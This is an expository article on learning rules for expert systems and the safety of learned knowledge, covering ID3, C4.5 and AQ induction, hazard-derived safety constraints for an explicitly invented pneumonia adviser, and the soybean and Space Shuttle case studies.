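# Machine learning in expert systems and the safety of learned knowledge

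## Expert systems, learned knowledge and the safety requirements

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field, such as diagnosing infections or finding faults in machines, where people would otherwise consult a human specialist. Its knowledge base holds facts and rules about the field. Its inference engine, a separate and more general program, applies them to a given case to draw conclusions. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built several of the early examples, including Dendral, which identified unknown organic molecules, and Mycin, which diagnosed infectious diseases. Companies widely adopted the technology in the 1980s.

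The knowledge in expert systems came mostly from interviews. An engineer questioned an expert, wrote the answers as if-then rules and tested them. Since the mid-1970s, algorithms have also produced rules from recorded cases, and neural networks and language models later became sources too. Learned knowledge means the rules, weights or facts in a knowledge base that an algorithm produced from data. It can be more accurate than anything an expert could dictate, but it has no author who can vouch for each item. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, the builder needs another reason to trust the knowledge.

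### A knowledge base of three rules

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, held that an expert system must be able to explain and justify its decisions on demand. He did not count a program that decides well but cannot explain itself as an expert system. Explanation is possible because the knowledge is separate from the program that uses it. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a survey for NASA, illustrated this separation with temperature conversion. A conventional program contains two instructions, one for each direction, while a knowledge-based program contains the single statement C = (F − 32) × 5/9, which a reasoning component that can solve equations uses both ways.

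Now take an invented adviser that sorts pneumonia patients by their risk of death into low, medium and high. (The adviser, its rules and all its cut-offs are made up for illustration, and nobody should treat a patient by them.) Suppose that its knowledge base consists of three rules:

- Rule 1: if the patient takes 30 or more breaths a minute, then breathing is strained.
- Rule 2: if breathing is strained and the patient is 65 or older, then the risk class is high.
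- Rule 3: if the patient has no risk class yet, then the risk class is low.

The inference engine runs what Michie called the recognize-act cycle. It keeps the current state of the case in a database. In each cycle it finds the rules whose "if" part matches the database, selects one and carries out its "then" part, which may change the database. In this example, the engine always selects the lowest-numbered rule that would add something new. A 71-year-old woman arrives taking 34 breaths a minute. In the first cycle, rules 1 and 3 match, and the engine selects rule 1 and records that breathing is strained. In the second cycle, rules 2 and 3 match, and the engine selects rule 2 and sets the class to high. Rule 3 no longer matches, so the engine stops. If the doctor asks why, the system displays the rules that fired, 1 and then 2.

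The way the engine selects among matching rules can change its conclusions. With the same knowledge base, an engine that preferred the highest-numbered rule would have fired rule 3 first and recorded a low class, then fired rules 1 and 2 and recorded a high one as well, so the patient's record would contradict itself. Rushby gave this as one reason such systems are hard to trust, since the selection strategy can lead to very different outputs from two very similar inputs.

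### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting rules from experts was the slow part of building expert systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important technical problems of knowledge engineering, the craft of building these systems. Michie credits him with the problem's common name, the "bottleneck". Experts were confident that they could state the rules they used, and at first engineers believed them. But in the mid-1980s, nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, Michie thought that no more than ten expert systems were earning money in the market.

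Tests at Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which he described as extensive and conclusive, showed that the more complex a skill is, the larger the share of it that the expert cannot put into words. This difficulty appears at quite modest levels of complexity and grows with the task, so builders cannot overcome it simply by being patient. Yet the same experts train apprentices without much difficulty, mainly by setting a well-chosen series of example cases and only to a small extent by dictating rules. Michie concluded that a program should learn as the apprentice does, with the expert supplying examples and an algorithm working out the rules.

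Rushby cites Cooke and McDonald, who found ample evidence from psychology that people often cannot report accurately on their own mental processes. They added that the format used to elicit knowledge affects what the engineer collects. An expert asked for if-then rules will produce them even if she doesn't think in rules.

Experts' judgement of cases is not necessarily a gold standard. Rushby describes an experiment by Dawes and Corrigan on predicting the grade averages of students at the University of Oregon. The expert judges' predictions had an average validity (a measure of how closely they tracked the real grades) of 0.37. Simple linear equations fitted to the judges' predictions did better than the judges, at 0.43. Equations with random weights reached 0.51, equations with equal weights 0.60, and an equation fitted to the students' actual grades 0.69.

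Michie called the source of correct answers that an algorithm learns from the "oracle". It can be an expert's decisions or what actually happened. For the pneumonia adviser, the oracle might be the doctors' decisions about whom to admit or the record of who died. An algorithm that learns from the doctors' decisions reproduces their errors as well as their skill. Deaths are more objective, but they also depend on the treatment each patient received, so learning from them causes other problems.

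John Fox, a cognitive scientist who led medical AI research at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, thought the literature had dwelt too much on experts' failings. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial for the *Knowledge Engineering Review*, Fox (1990) accepted the evidence of bias and warned against taking expert knowledge at face value. He also drew on the psychologist James Shanteau's list of what good experts do well, which includes knowing when to make an exception to a general rule, knowing which decisions not to make, and adapting when conditions change. These abilities are hard to extract in an interview, and there is no obvious reason to expect them in a table of past cases either.

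### What a learned rule lacks

Suppose a chest physician dictated rule 2. She can explain why she chose 65 and say that she had in mind adults who come in from home, so the rule may not suit people already on a ward. If the rule misfires, its users can ask her about it. Now suppose an algorithm produced the same rule from a hospital's records, but with 63 in place of 65. The threshold is 63 because that value best separated the patients in those records who died from those who survived. Strictly, the rule applies only to the mix of patients that hospital admitted. Nobody has stated a reason or a scope for it, so if it misfires, its users can only go back to the data.

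Data can mislead in ways that a carefully designed algorithm cannot correct. If doctors treat one group of patients especially aggressively, that group may have a lower death rate, and its illness will appear to be protective. Researchers on a pneumonia project found such a pattern in the 1990s. This is called confounding, because an unrecorded factor, here the treatment, produces the pattern, and acting on it does harm.

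Omissions are a further difficulty. Michie noted that an induction algorithm leaves out any measurement it does not need to sort its examples, even one the expert thought relevant. He regarded such measurements as logically redundant but suspected that the expert used them in his or her own thinking. For safety, this suspicion deserves more weight than he gave it, because a clinical sign that matters in one patient out of a thousand may make no difference to a few hundred ordinary cases, and the algorithm will then drop it.

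Written rules also have faults. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who called the rules that one gets by studying people "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate" and described how developers add a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones miss. After some years of this, few people may remember why a given rule is there. If learned knowledge takes the form of readable rules, an expert can still review it. In Michie's laboratory, the expert asked whether she understood each rule and could check it in her head, and if she was dissatisfied, she supplied new examples or edited the rule. But she reviewed each rule only after it had been learned, and it is easy to approve a plausible rule with a wrong cut-off.

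### Sound systems and safe ones

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system suit the real task. Rushby defines the terms a little more narrowly, with verification tracing each level of specification and the code back to the level above, and validation testing the finished program against its users' original requirements. Both need a statement of what the system is for, and expert systems often had none. Rushby repeats Green and Keyes's description of a vicious circle in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because nobody required it. In *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) justified breaking the circle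 on the grounds that a poor system may make errors that cost its users money or cause human suffering.

Safety engineers start from possible harm. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, it is a hazard when a patient with failing circulation is sent home labelled "low risk", even if she recovers. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes the engineer's work as avoiding hazards and limiting the harm when accidents still happen. It advises treating learned models as unreliable components in a system that must be safe anyway. Engineers bring this reasoning together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

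Fox spent much of his career on the problem that a system can pass every check for correctness and still be hazardous. In a 1990 editorial, he complained that AI research had neglected sound decision procedures, meaning principled ways of weighing probabilities against costs and benefits, but he argued that soundness would not be enough. A decision system also has to cope with degraded data, work out which decision the situation calls for, and change its goals when the situation changes. When it errs, people must be able to establish why, and where practical a skilled supervisor must be able to overrule it. Classical decision theory offered little guidance on these requirements, and Fox thought its inflexibility in the face of unexpected events might itself make close supervision necessary.

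Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, named two kinds of safety, intrinsic and consequential. Intrinsic safety concerns the integrity of the knowledge base and of the programs that apply it, as with any software. Consequential safety concerns what happens when someone acts on the system's advice. A knowledge base with no demonstrable error, run by programs that work as intended, may still give unsafe advice, because knowledge is always incomplete and often uncertain, and its limits may be poorly understood.

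For example, a 40-year-old man might arrive taking 18 breaths a minute, with a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) of 80, which is dangerously low. None of the three invented rules includes blood pressure, so Rule 3 still fires and the adviser classes him as low risk. A logician could prove that the rules do not contradict one another and that the engine applied them correctly. Lucas (1995) argued in *Logic engineering in medicine* that logical languages, with their exact notions of consistency, soundness and completeness, give medical systems a solid foundation. That is true of the intrinsic side, but proving the rules consistent would not prevent this man from being misclassified.

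Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, pointed out that a high-quality system that runs exactly as its makers intended can still give bad clinical advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions or the local hospital lacks a resource needed to follow the advice.

Fox tried to build the remedy into the software through the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project, which he set up in the early 1990s. The project looked for general rules of safe reasoning and for a decision procedure that would apply them explicitly. He later said that the idea did not catch on commercially. In *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, he said that in commercial tools "safety always takes a back seat". He also conceded that researchers were not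 yet clear what "safe" means in computational terms. Without a general definition, builders have to define safety separately for each system and each use.

Learned knowledge makes this harder because it weakens safety arguments based on inspecting the rules. In *Guest Editorial*, written for a *Knowledge Engineering Review* issue on safety, Robertson (1997) contrasted neural networks with traditional safety engineering, which tries to understand precisely everything a system might do. Neural methods suit unpredictable situations where that is impractical, but their safety arguments must rest on statistics, above all on an estimate of how robust the network is to inputs it was not trained on. A paper by Sharkey and Sharkey in the issue discussed what such arguments might look like. Other papers covered explaining designs to people from different engineering cultures, fitting new techniques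 into established failure analysis, and automated help in constructing safety arguments. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still called it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned subsystems in safety-critical applications, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes "research agenda" in its subtitle.

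Robertson also insisted that safety depends on where and how people use the system. Occasional inaccuracy may be acceptable in a system that supports an operator rather than replacing him. This argument needs caution, because Rushby records folklore among engineers that users usually either rely on a decision aid completely or ignore it. If that is even partly true, having a doctor in the loop is weaker protection than it appears, and the system's own behaviour needs firm limits.

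### Three kinds of requirement

Rushby's starting point was that AI programs generally had no requirements documents. Failures could therefore go unnoticed, because almost any output looks reasonable at the time and the error may be discovered only at an autopsy or when a mechanic strips the engine down. He accepted that some of the difficulty of writing requirements was real, because developers find out what such a system can do while they are building it. He proposed separating the requirements that are hard to state from the rest.

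Service requirements cover everything unrelated to expertise, including input and output formats, speed, and the kind of explanation the system must offer. Developers can write these as rigorously as they would for any other program. Competency requirements concern knowledge and skill. Rushby divided them into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human experts, and minimum competency, which is the worst performance allowed. He noted that the minimum competency may have much in common with a safety specification.

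His example is AALPS, an expert system from SRI International that planned how to load an army division's tanks and helicopters onto transport aircraft. The desired competency is a near-optimal loading plan. An optimal plan is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is optimal. But crews may drop the heavy equipment by parachute in flight, and the aircraft must stay stable while the equipment moves through the hold and drops. The minimum competency can therefore be stated precisely as keeping the aerodynamic trim within certain limits at every stage of unloading. A separate program can check this by computing the centre of gravity at each stage, and it needs no knowledge of how to plan a good load.

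The desired competency can be hard to define, as an evaluation of the medical system Mycin shows. A panel of experts judged Mycin's recommendations mixed in with those of nine people, ranging from students to faculty members. It rated Mycin correct in only 65% of cases, but none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. Whether 65% is good enough depends on whom Mycin is compared with, and the scores themselves rest on the panel's opinion. Rushby advised agreeing on the standard of comparison before construction begins and keeping to it.

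He was cautious about the minimum competency too, saying only that there is some hope that developers can *sometimes* define it precisely. Where they can, this is important for learned knowledge, because a minimum competency requirement describes the answers the system may give, regardless of where its rules came from. A hospital can therefore write the requirement before anyone has chosen an algorithm or collected any records. It should do so, because people who have already seen what a system does will be tempted to require exactly that.

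### From hazard to safety constraint

A safety constraint is a checkable statement of what the system must always or never conclude for a stated class of cases. Designers derive these constraints from a hazard analysis. Fox and Thomson recommended starting every project with a limited hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic search for ways the system could contribute to harm. The result places the application on one of four tentative risk levels, from significant avoidable hazards down to no identifiable consequence for any patient's health, and the level determines how stringent the later work must be. Designers must address each hazard, and the tests must show that they have done so.

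Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to a learned system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from data to recommend treatment for sepsis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* compares this approach with another, which is to show that the learned component has desirable general properties, such as robustness and interpretability, and base the safety argument on those. The paper judges that this alternative helps to show that the component is trustworthy but does not fully address how clinicians and the system interact.

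For the invented adviser the harm to prevent is the death of someone whom a hospital bed would have saved. Three hazards come to mind quickly. The adviser might class a patient with failing circulation as low risk, so that the doctor sends him home. A patient might get worse, and the adviser, given the new readings, might lower her class and reassure the staff. Or nobody has taken one of the measurements, and the adviser treats the blank as if it were a normal value. Each hazard yields one constraint:

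- S1. The adviser never classes a patient with low blood pressure as low risk.
- S2. A worse vital sign never lowers the risk class.
- S3. If a required measurement is missing, the adviser gives no class.

These requirements are still too loose to check. We write c(x) for the class that the adviser gives to a patient record x, and order the classes low < medium < high. S1 then requires that c(x) is not low if the systolic pressure in x is below 90. S2 requires that c(y) ≥ c(x) whenever x and y are complete records that agree in everything except that one vital sign is worse in y. S3 needs a list of the required measurements, and an output "no class" that the screen displays differently from "low".

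S2 also needs a definition of "worse", which only clinicians can supply. This is easy for oxygen saturation, where lower is always worse. But body temperature is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so clinicians have to say where the turning point lies. A breach of S2 shows up only when one compares two answers, whereas a single answer can break S1 or S3.

The three rules from the beginning obey S2, because a faster breathing rate can only raise the class and no other vital sign has any effect. They break S1, as the case of the 40-year-old man showed. They also break S3, because if nobody has counted the patient's breaths, rule 1 cannot fire and rule 3 classes the patient as low. Both failures come from rule 3, which a programmer might have added only to make sure the system always gives an answer.

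### Could the author of the constraints write the rules?

Someone may object that using constraints such as S1 to S3 defeats the purpose of learning. The builders turned to learning because experts cannot state their rules, but S1 to S3 are rules that experts stated. On this view, anyone who can write such constraints correctly could also write the whole knowledge base.

AALPS suggests why this does not follow. Checking an aircraft's trim takes a calculation, while finding a good load takes expertise, so a person may be able to check a load without being able to find a good one. The same gap exists for the adviser, and we can measure it by counting the possible tables of advice that meet the constraints. Suppose there are three vital signs, such as blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and each is either normal or abnormal. There are then eight kinds of patient and, with three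 classes, 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tables. S1 removes the low class for the four kinds of patient with low blood pressure, which leaves 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 tables. Adding S2 reduces the number to 84. With heart rate as a fourth sign, there are about 43 million possible tables, of which 2,008 meet both constraints.

The safety requirements rule out nearly all possible tables but still leave too many to choose among by intuition. One of the remaining tables classes every patient as high risk, which meets all three requirements but is useless to a hospital with a limited number of beds. Choosing well requires knowing how much weight to give a fast breathing rate relative to low oxygen. Experts are bad at providing such weights when asked for rules, but a few thousand recorded cases may supply them. S2 requires much less knowledge, only which direction of change in a measurement is worse.

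The objection still has some force. In the Oregon experiment, equations with equal weights reached 0.60, against 0.69 for the equation fitted to outcomes, even though they use little more than the direction of each piece of evidence. A hospital that can write S2 could therefore also write a crude scoring rule, and it should find out whether the learned knowledge beats that rule by enough to justify the extra work of assuring it. The Oregon equations predicted grades, so the margin could be larger or smaller for pneumonia deaths.

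It can also be hard to state the constraints. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, used recommendations that its designers had classed as safe or unsafe. The paper acknowledges that these classes could be called subjective, since sepsis resuscitation has no agreed correct answer and an unusual dose may be right for an unusual patient. The designers chose unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate and had an independent panel of intensive care doctors validate them. S1 is open to a similar objection, because some healthy people have low blood pressure all their lives and the constraint will wrongly deny them a low class. A hospital can knowingly accept this error, because an unnecessary night on a ward is a much smaller harm than a death at home.

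A hazard that nobody thought of is more serious. A patient with an immune system weakened by chemotherapy may have fairly normal vital signs and still be in great danger from pneumonia. S1, S2 and S3 would all allow the adviser to class her as low risk, and no constraint will prevent this unless someone at the hazard analysis thinks of such patients.

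## Learning rules from recorded cases

The constraints on the invented pneumonia adviser rule out most tables of advice but still leave dozens or thousands, and a hospital can use its past cases to choose among them. Rule induction derives general if-then rules from recorded cases with known outcomes. Expert systems mostly used two families of algorithm for this. Ross Quinlan's ID3 (1979) and its successor C4.5 (1993) grow decision trees, which sort cases by testing one attribute after another. Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithms, which date back to 1969, build rules one at a time until the rules cover every example of a class. Both families start from a table with one row per case, one column per attribute and a final column for the class.

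Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 died. These figures, like the adviser, are invented. The two recorded attributes are whether systolic blood pressure was below 90 and whether the patient had asthma.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, asthma | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Low pressure, no asthma | 170 | 59 | 34.7% |
| Pressure not low, asthma | 70 | 3 | 4.3% |
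| Pressure not low, no asthma | 730 | 37 | 5.1% |

### Entropy and information gain

ID3 begins with all the patients in one group and looks for the attribute that best separates those who died from those who lived. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of information. If a fraction p of the group died, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

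Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group had the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half died. (With more than two classes, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the classes.) For the whole group of patients, the entropy is H(0.1) = 0.469.

The information gain of an attribute is the amount by which splitting on it lowers the average entropy:

Gain = H(whole group) − Σ (share of cases in subgroup) × H(subgroup)

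Splitting on blood pressure produces a group of 200 patients with 60 deaths and a group of 800 with 40 deaths. Their entropies are H(0.3) = 0.881 and H(0.05) = 0.286, so the gain is 0.469 − (0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286), or about 0.064 bits. Splitting on asthma produces a group of 100 patients with 4 deaths and a group of 900 with 96 deaths, for a gain of about 0.004 bits. ID3 therefore splits on blood pressure first.

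It then repeats the calculation inside each new group. Among the 200 patients with low pressure, asthma now has a gain of about 0.058 bits, because 1 in 30 of the asthmatics died against 59 in 170 of the others. Among the remaining 800, the gain is less than 0.0001 bits, and a sensible stopping rule ends that branch. The tree has three leaves, as the end points are called. If the hospital calls a leaf low risk when its death rate is below the overall 10%, and high risk otherwise, the paths to the leaves become three rules, which replace the hand-written ones:

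- R1: if blood pressure is not low, then the risk class is low.
- R2: if blood pressure is low and the patient has asthma, then the risk class is low.
- R3: if blood pressure is low and the patient does not have asthma, then the risk class is high.

R2 breaks the constraint S1 and is dangerous, because the asthmatics probably survived thanks to treatment that the table does not record. The algorithm's arithmetic is correct, and R2 describes those 30 patients accurately.

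ID3 is also greedy: it picks the best single split at each step and never revises it. This can make it miss a pattern that only appears when two attributes are combined. Suppose a machine has two duplicate temperature sensors, each reading high half the time, and a fault exists exactly when they disagree. Knowing one reading leaves the chance of a fault at one half, so each sensor has a gain of zero. The two readings together determine whether there is a fault, but a program that stops when no attribute has any gain would not find this rule.

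### What C4.5 added

Information gain favours attributes with many values. If someone left the patient's record number in the table, splitting on it would put each of the 1,000 patients in a group of one. Every group would be pure, so the gain would be the full 0.469 bits, far more than for blood pressure, even though a record number predicts nothing about the next patient. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is large when an attribute scatters the cases into many small groups. The record number then scores 0.469 / 9.97, or 0.047, and blood pressure scores higher, at 0.064 / 0.722, or 0.088.

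C4.5 also handles numeric attributes such as age. It sorts the recorded values and tries a cut-off between each neighbouring pair, so a learned rule may contain 63 where a physician would have said 65. If a case has no value for an attribute, C4.5 splits the case across all the branches in proportion to the training cases in each, then combines the results. This lets it classify incomplete cases, but S3 requires the adviser to give no class when a required measurement is missing.

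Finally, C4.5 prunes the large tree it has grown, replacing a branch with a single leaf wherever it estimates that the leaf would make no more errors on future cases. Pruning helps to avoid rules that fit only chance patterns in the data, but its results depend on what counts as an error. By default, C4.5 labels each leaf with its most common class. Most patients in all three leaves of the pneumonia tree survived, so C4.5 would label every leaf "survives". It would then prune the tree to a single "survives" leaf, which would be right for 90% of the patients but would never predict a death.

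### Covering algorithms

AQ works on one class at a time. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) calls a single test, such as "pressure = low", a selector. Selectors joined by "and" form a complex, and complexes joined by "or" form a cover. The cover must include all examples of the class and no examples of other classes. It becomes the "if" part of the rule.

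To build a cover for the patients who died, AQ picks one of them as a seed, say a man with low pressure and fast breathing. It then looks for the most general complexes that include him and exclude every survivor. If one survivor had low pressure with normal breathing and another had normal pressure with fast breathing, the complex needs both tests, "low pressure and fast breathing", to exclude them. AQ usually finds several candidates and ranks them by a criterion that the user sets, such as how many deaths each one covers or how short it is. It keeps the best, sets aside the deaths it covers, and repeats the process with a new seed from the remaining deaths until none are left.

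This procedure finds no rule for the 1,000 invented patients when it is applied strictly, because each of the four kinds of patient includes some who survived and some who died. Practical programs therefore allow some exceptions or discard weak complexes afterwards.

The form of the output also differs. Every path in a decision tree begins with the same test, so each patient reaches exactly one leaf. AQ's complexes are independent, which makes each easier to read alone. But a new patient may match complexes for two classes or for none, and the program then needs another procedure to classify that patient.

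### The soybean experiment

The best-known evidence for induction comes from the diagnosis of soybean diseases. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980, reprinted 1999) compared two knowledge bases for this task. One encoded plant pathologists' accounts of how they made diagnoses. An AQ program induced the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) described the resulting system, PLANT/ds, which covered 17 diseases. The team chose 41 descriptors, mostly things a grower could observe in the field, such as the time of year and the colour of leaf spots.

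A rule in PLANT/ds can hold to a degree. The expert rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions, which carry 80% of the weight, and two confirmatory ones, which carry 20%. A plant found in August with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves might meet all three significant conditions and one of the two confirmatory ones, for a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. In the team's example, the same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, which the system lists as an alternative. If the grower misreads the leaf and reports the mildew on the lower surface, the diagnosis changes to downy mildew, which rises to 0.90, while powdery mildew drops to 0.64, just below the cut-off of 0.65.

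The team tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| Result on 340 cases | Expert rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules rarely missed the disease altogether, but they were much worse at ranking it first. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, quote figures from a 1976 version of the experiment of 83% for the experts' rules and over 99% for the induced ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on the version, but induction did better by a wide margin in both.

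The experiment compared two ways of getting knowledge from experts, and their examples were the better source, which agrees with what Michie found in Edinburgh. The result does not show that the learned rules reflected more knowledge of soybeans than the pathologists had, because people had chosen the descriptors and their permitted values, and pathologists had diagnosed the training cases.

The induced rules also had gaps that the test could not reveal. In PLANT/ds, the induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions. The second requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no condition on colour. These conditions were enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the study, but an eighteenth disease that damaged the seeds without changing their size or affecting the leaves would also satisfy them.

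### Errors in the soybean data

Many later researchers tested their algorithms on a public copy of the soybean data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for *Soybean (Large)* (1988) lists 307 cases with 35 attributes and 19 classes. Earlier work had used only 15 of the classes. In the early 1990s, Marion Edwards at the University of Buckingham tried to reproduce some of the published results by hand and failed, even for simple rules. Bloedorn passed Edwards's findings to the repository in *Soybean data explanation* (1992).

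Edwards found 144 test cases that recorded a normal stem even though the plant had lodged, meaning its stem had fallen over. Another 39 gave a colour for stem cankers that were recorded as absent. A coding error probably caused most of the first group. "Stem lodging" was the only attribute whose values were listed as "yes" then "no", while the others ran from "absent" to "present", so someone had apparently swapped the two codes. When she reversed them, nearly all the contradictions in the first group disappeared.

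She also found problems in two of the expert rules. The published rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten archived cases had more than normal, which suggests that someone printed "<" for ">". For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule normal or lower. Michalski's group sent her another file, but it did not match the published description either. The original comparison may still be sound, but if the misprint was already in the rules that the team tested, it lowered the experts' score.

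Correcting the contradictions raised the average rate of correct identification in Edwards's own tests only from 82.9% to 83.0%. But the rule for brown stem rot produced 73 fewer false identifications. A reversed column had damaged that rule, and no other rule used the column. Anyone who judges learned knowledge by its average accuracy could miss an error like this, even if it is an important one.

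### What pruning removes

Michalski and colleagues applied AQ15, a later program in the family, to three medical problems, using data from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. Four times, they trained it on a random 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They also tried a drastic form of pruning they called truncation, which kept only the complex that covered the most training cases in each class.

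| | Lymphography | Breast cancer recurrence | Site of primary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 148 | 286 | 339 |
| Classes | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Accuracy, all complexes | 81% | 66% | 39% |
| Accuracy, one complex per class | 82% | 68% | 29% |
| Complexes before and after | 12 and 4 | 41 and 2 | 104 and 20 |
| Specialists' accuracy | 85% (estimate) | 64% | 42% |

The paper concludes that the program performed at the level of human experts. The doctors' 85% for lymphography, X-ray imaging of the lymphatic system, is a specialist's guess, as nobody had tested them. The breast cancer figures are less impressive than they look. Because 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence, always predicting "no recurrence" would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the program or the five specialists. The tumour result is the most convincing of the three, since a random choice would have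 been right only 5% of the time.

Truncation reduced the breast cancer rules from 41 complexes to 2 without loss of accuracy. For the primary tumour, where each complex covered only about two patients on average, it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. Michalski and colleagues note that a complex that covers few cases of its own may describe a rare exception or may reflect an error in the data. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two from the count alone. A physician might know that one of the patients had a weakened immune system and that her death was therefore a real exception, not an error in the data.

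AQ15 can still classify a patient whose matching complex has been removed. It compares her with the remaining complexes and gives each class a score. In each complex, a test she passes counts as 1, and a test she fails counts as the share of the attribute's possible values that the test allows. The program multiplies these numbers together, then multiplies the product by the share of training cases that the complex covers.

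After truncation has removed R2 from the invented rules, a patient with low pressure and asthma matches neither of the remaining rules, so the program scores both. R1 fails on pressure and scores ½ × 800/1,000 = 0.40. R3 passes on pressure but fails on asthma, and scores 1 × ½ × 170/1,000 = 0.085. The program still classes her as low risk, because low-risk patients are so common. This conclusion is dangerous, but an expert reading the knowledge base would find nothing to object to, because the rule that stated it is gone. A builder who prunes rules therefore needs to check how the system handles the cases those rules used to cover.

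Statistical pruning would probably not have removed R2, because it removes only patterns that could be due to chance, and this pattern is real. If asthmatics with low pressure died at the 30% rate of the whole low-pressure group, one death or none among 30 of them would occur about three times in 10,000.

### Induction as a product

Companies began selling induction tools in the early 1980s. Expert-Ease, from Intelligent Terminals Ltd in Glasgow, ran on a personal computer and accepted up to about 300 examples with at most 31 attributes. It used ACLS, which extended ID3 to handle numerical attributes. ExTran, a more powerful product from the same company, ran on larger machines and could explain its conclusions.

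Rocketdyne, which made the Space Shuttle's main engines, used Expert-Ease and ExTran to analyse test firings. Each firing produced hundreds of sensor readings, and the senior engineers who could interpret them were becoming scarce. Modesitt reports in *Inductive Knowledge Acquisition Experience with Commercial Tools for Space Shuttle Main Engine Testing* that a mechanical engineer with very little training described 42 examples of faults in a high-pressure oxygen pump by nine attributes. Expert-Ease turned them into a working module with 48 rules. By early 1988 the full system, called Scotty, had 48 modules. ExTran had induced about 1,400 rules from roughly 1,100 examples, and another 125 rules involved human intervention. By mid-1988 engineers were running parts of Scotty alongside the existing procedure to check the system's validity.

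There were more rules than examples in both cases. The tool's way of counting rules may explain part of this, but a knowledge base about as long as its list of examples has not generalised much, and its answers on new cases deserve suspicion. Modesitt, who had helped to build the system and was enthusiastic about induction, said that if a developer put hundreds of examples with dozens of attributes into one module, the expert could not understand the resulting rules. "Who would be willing to verify that the resulting rule set is accurate?" he asked. He wanted an engineer to divide the problem into small parts first and induce a separate module for each, and he thought most of the expertise went into this division. ExTran encouraged the practice by warning when a rule grew too long.

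Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, doubted that such tools removed the bottleneck. He asked why experts who cannot say what they know should be able to supply an adequate set of examples. He also pointed out that adding a single example could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree. Bratko and Michie replied that experts had regularly been found able to supply good examples, starting with the soybean result, and that induction had produced better results than interviews in many practical projects. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

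The projects support Bratko and Michie on the practical question, since people did build useful systems this way. Bloomfield's doubts carry more weight when errors are dangerous. He wanted builders to estimate how serious a wrong classification would be before deciding to use induction, and to justify each rule by more than its plausibility. He also reported that the distributors of Expert-Ease warned that it did not suit fields where chance plays an important part, as it does in deaths from pneumonia.

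### Attributes and class labels

A learning algorithm can only use the columns it is given. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a plane and asked it to recognise those on the line Y = X. The program could compare X and Y only with fixed numbers, not with each other, so it divided the plane into rectangles and never found the rule. Bratko and Michie replied that adding a column showing whether X equals Y would have solved the problem, and that a person writing rules in the same limited language would have done no better. They were right, but a person would have noticed that the language was inadequate.

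Webb (1996), in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*, pointed out that algorithms can construct new attributes from existing ones but cannot supply a factor outside their starting vocabulary. Only a person can add that factor, often only after trying to build a knowledge base and seeing it fail. In the pneumonia table, the missing factor is treatment. Data on more patients would make the death rate behind R2 more precise but leave the rule just as misleading.

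Including an irrelevant attribute can also do harm. Bloomfield repeats an example of John Fox's in which every patient in the training set has a different age. Age then separates the cases perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Bratko and Michie thought newer programs detected such attributes reliably if the training set was not too small.

The class column needs as much care as the others. "Died" could mean died in hospital or died within 30 days. If the hospital counts only deaths on its own wards, a patient who died at home after doctors wrongly discharged her goes into the table as a survivor. The algorithm will then learn that patients like her are safe to send home. The hospital should settle the definition during the hazard analysis, before anyone extracts the records, because the definition determines which harm the rules can predict.

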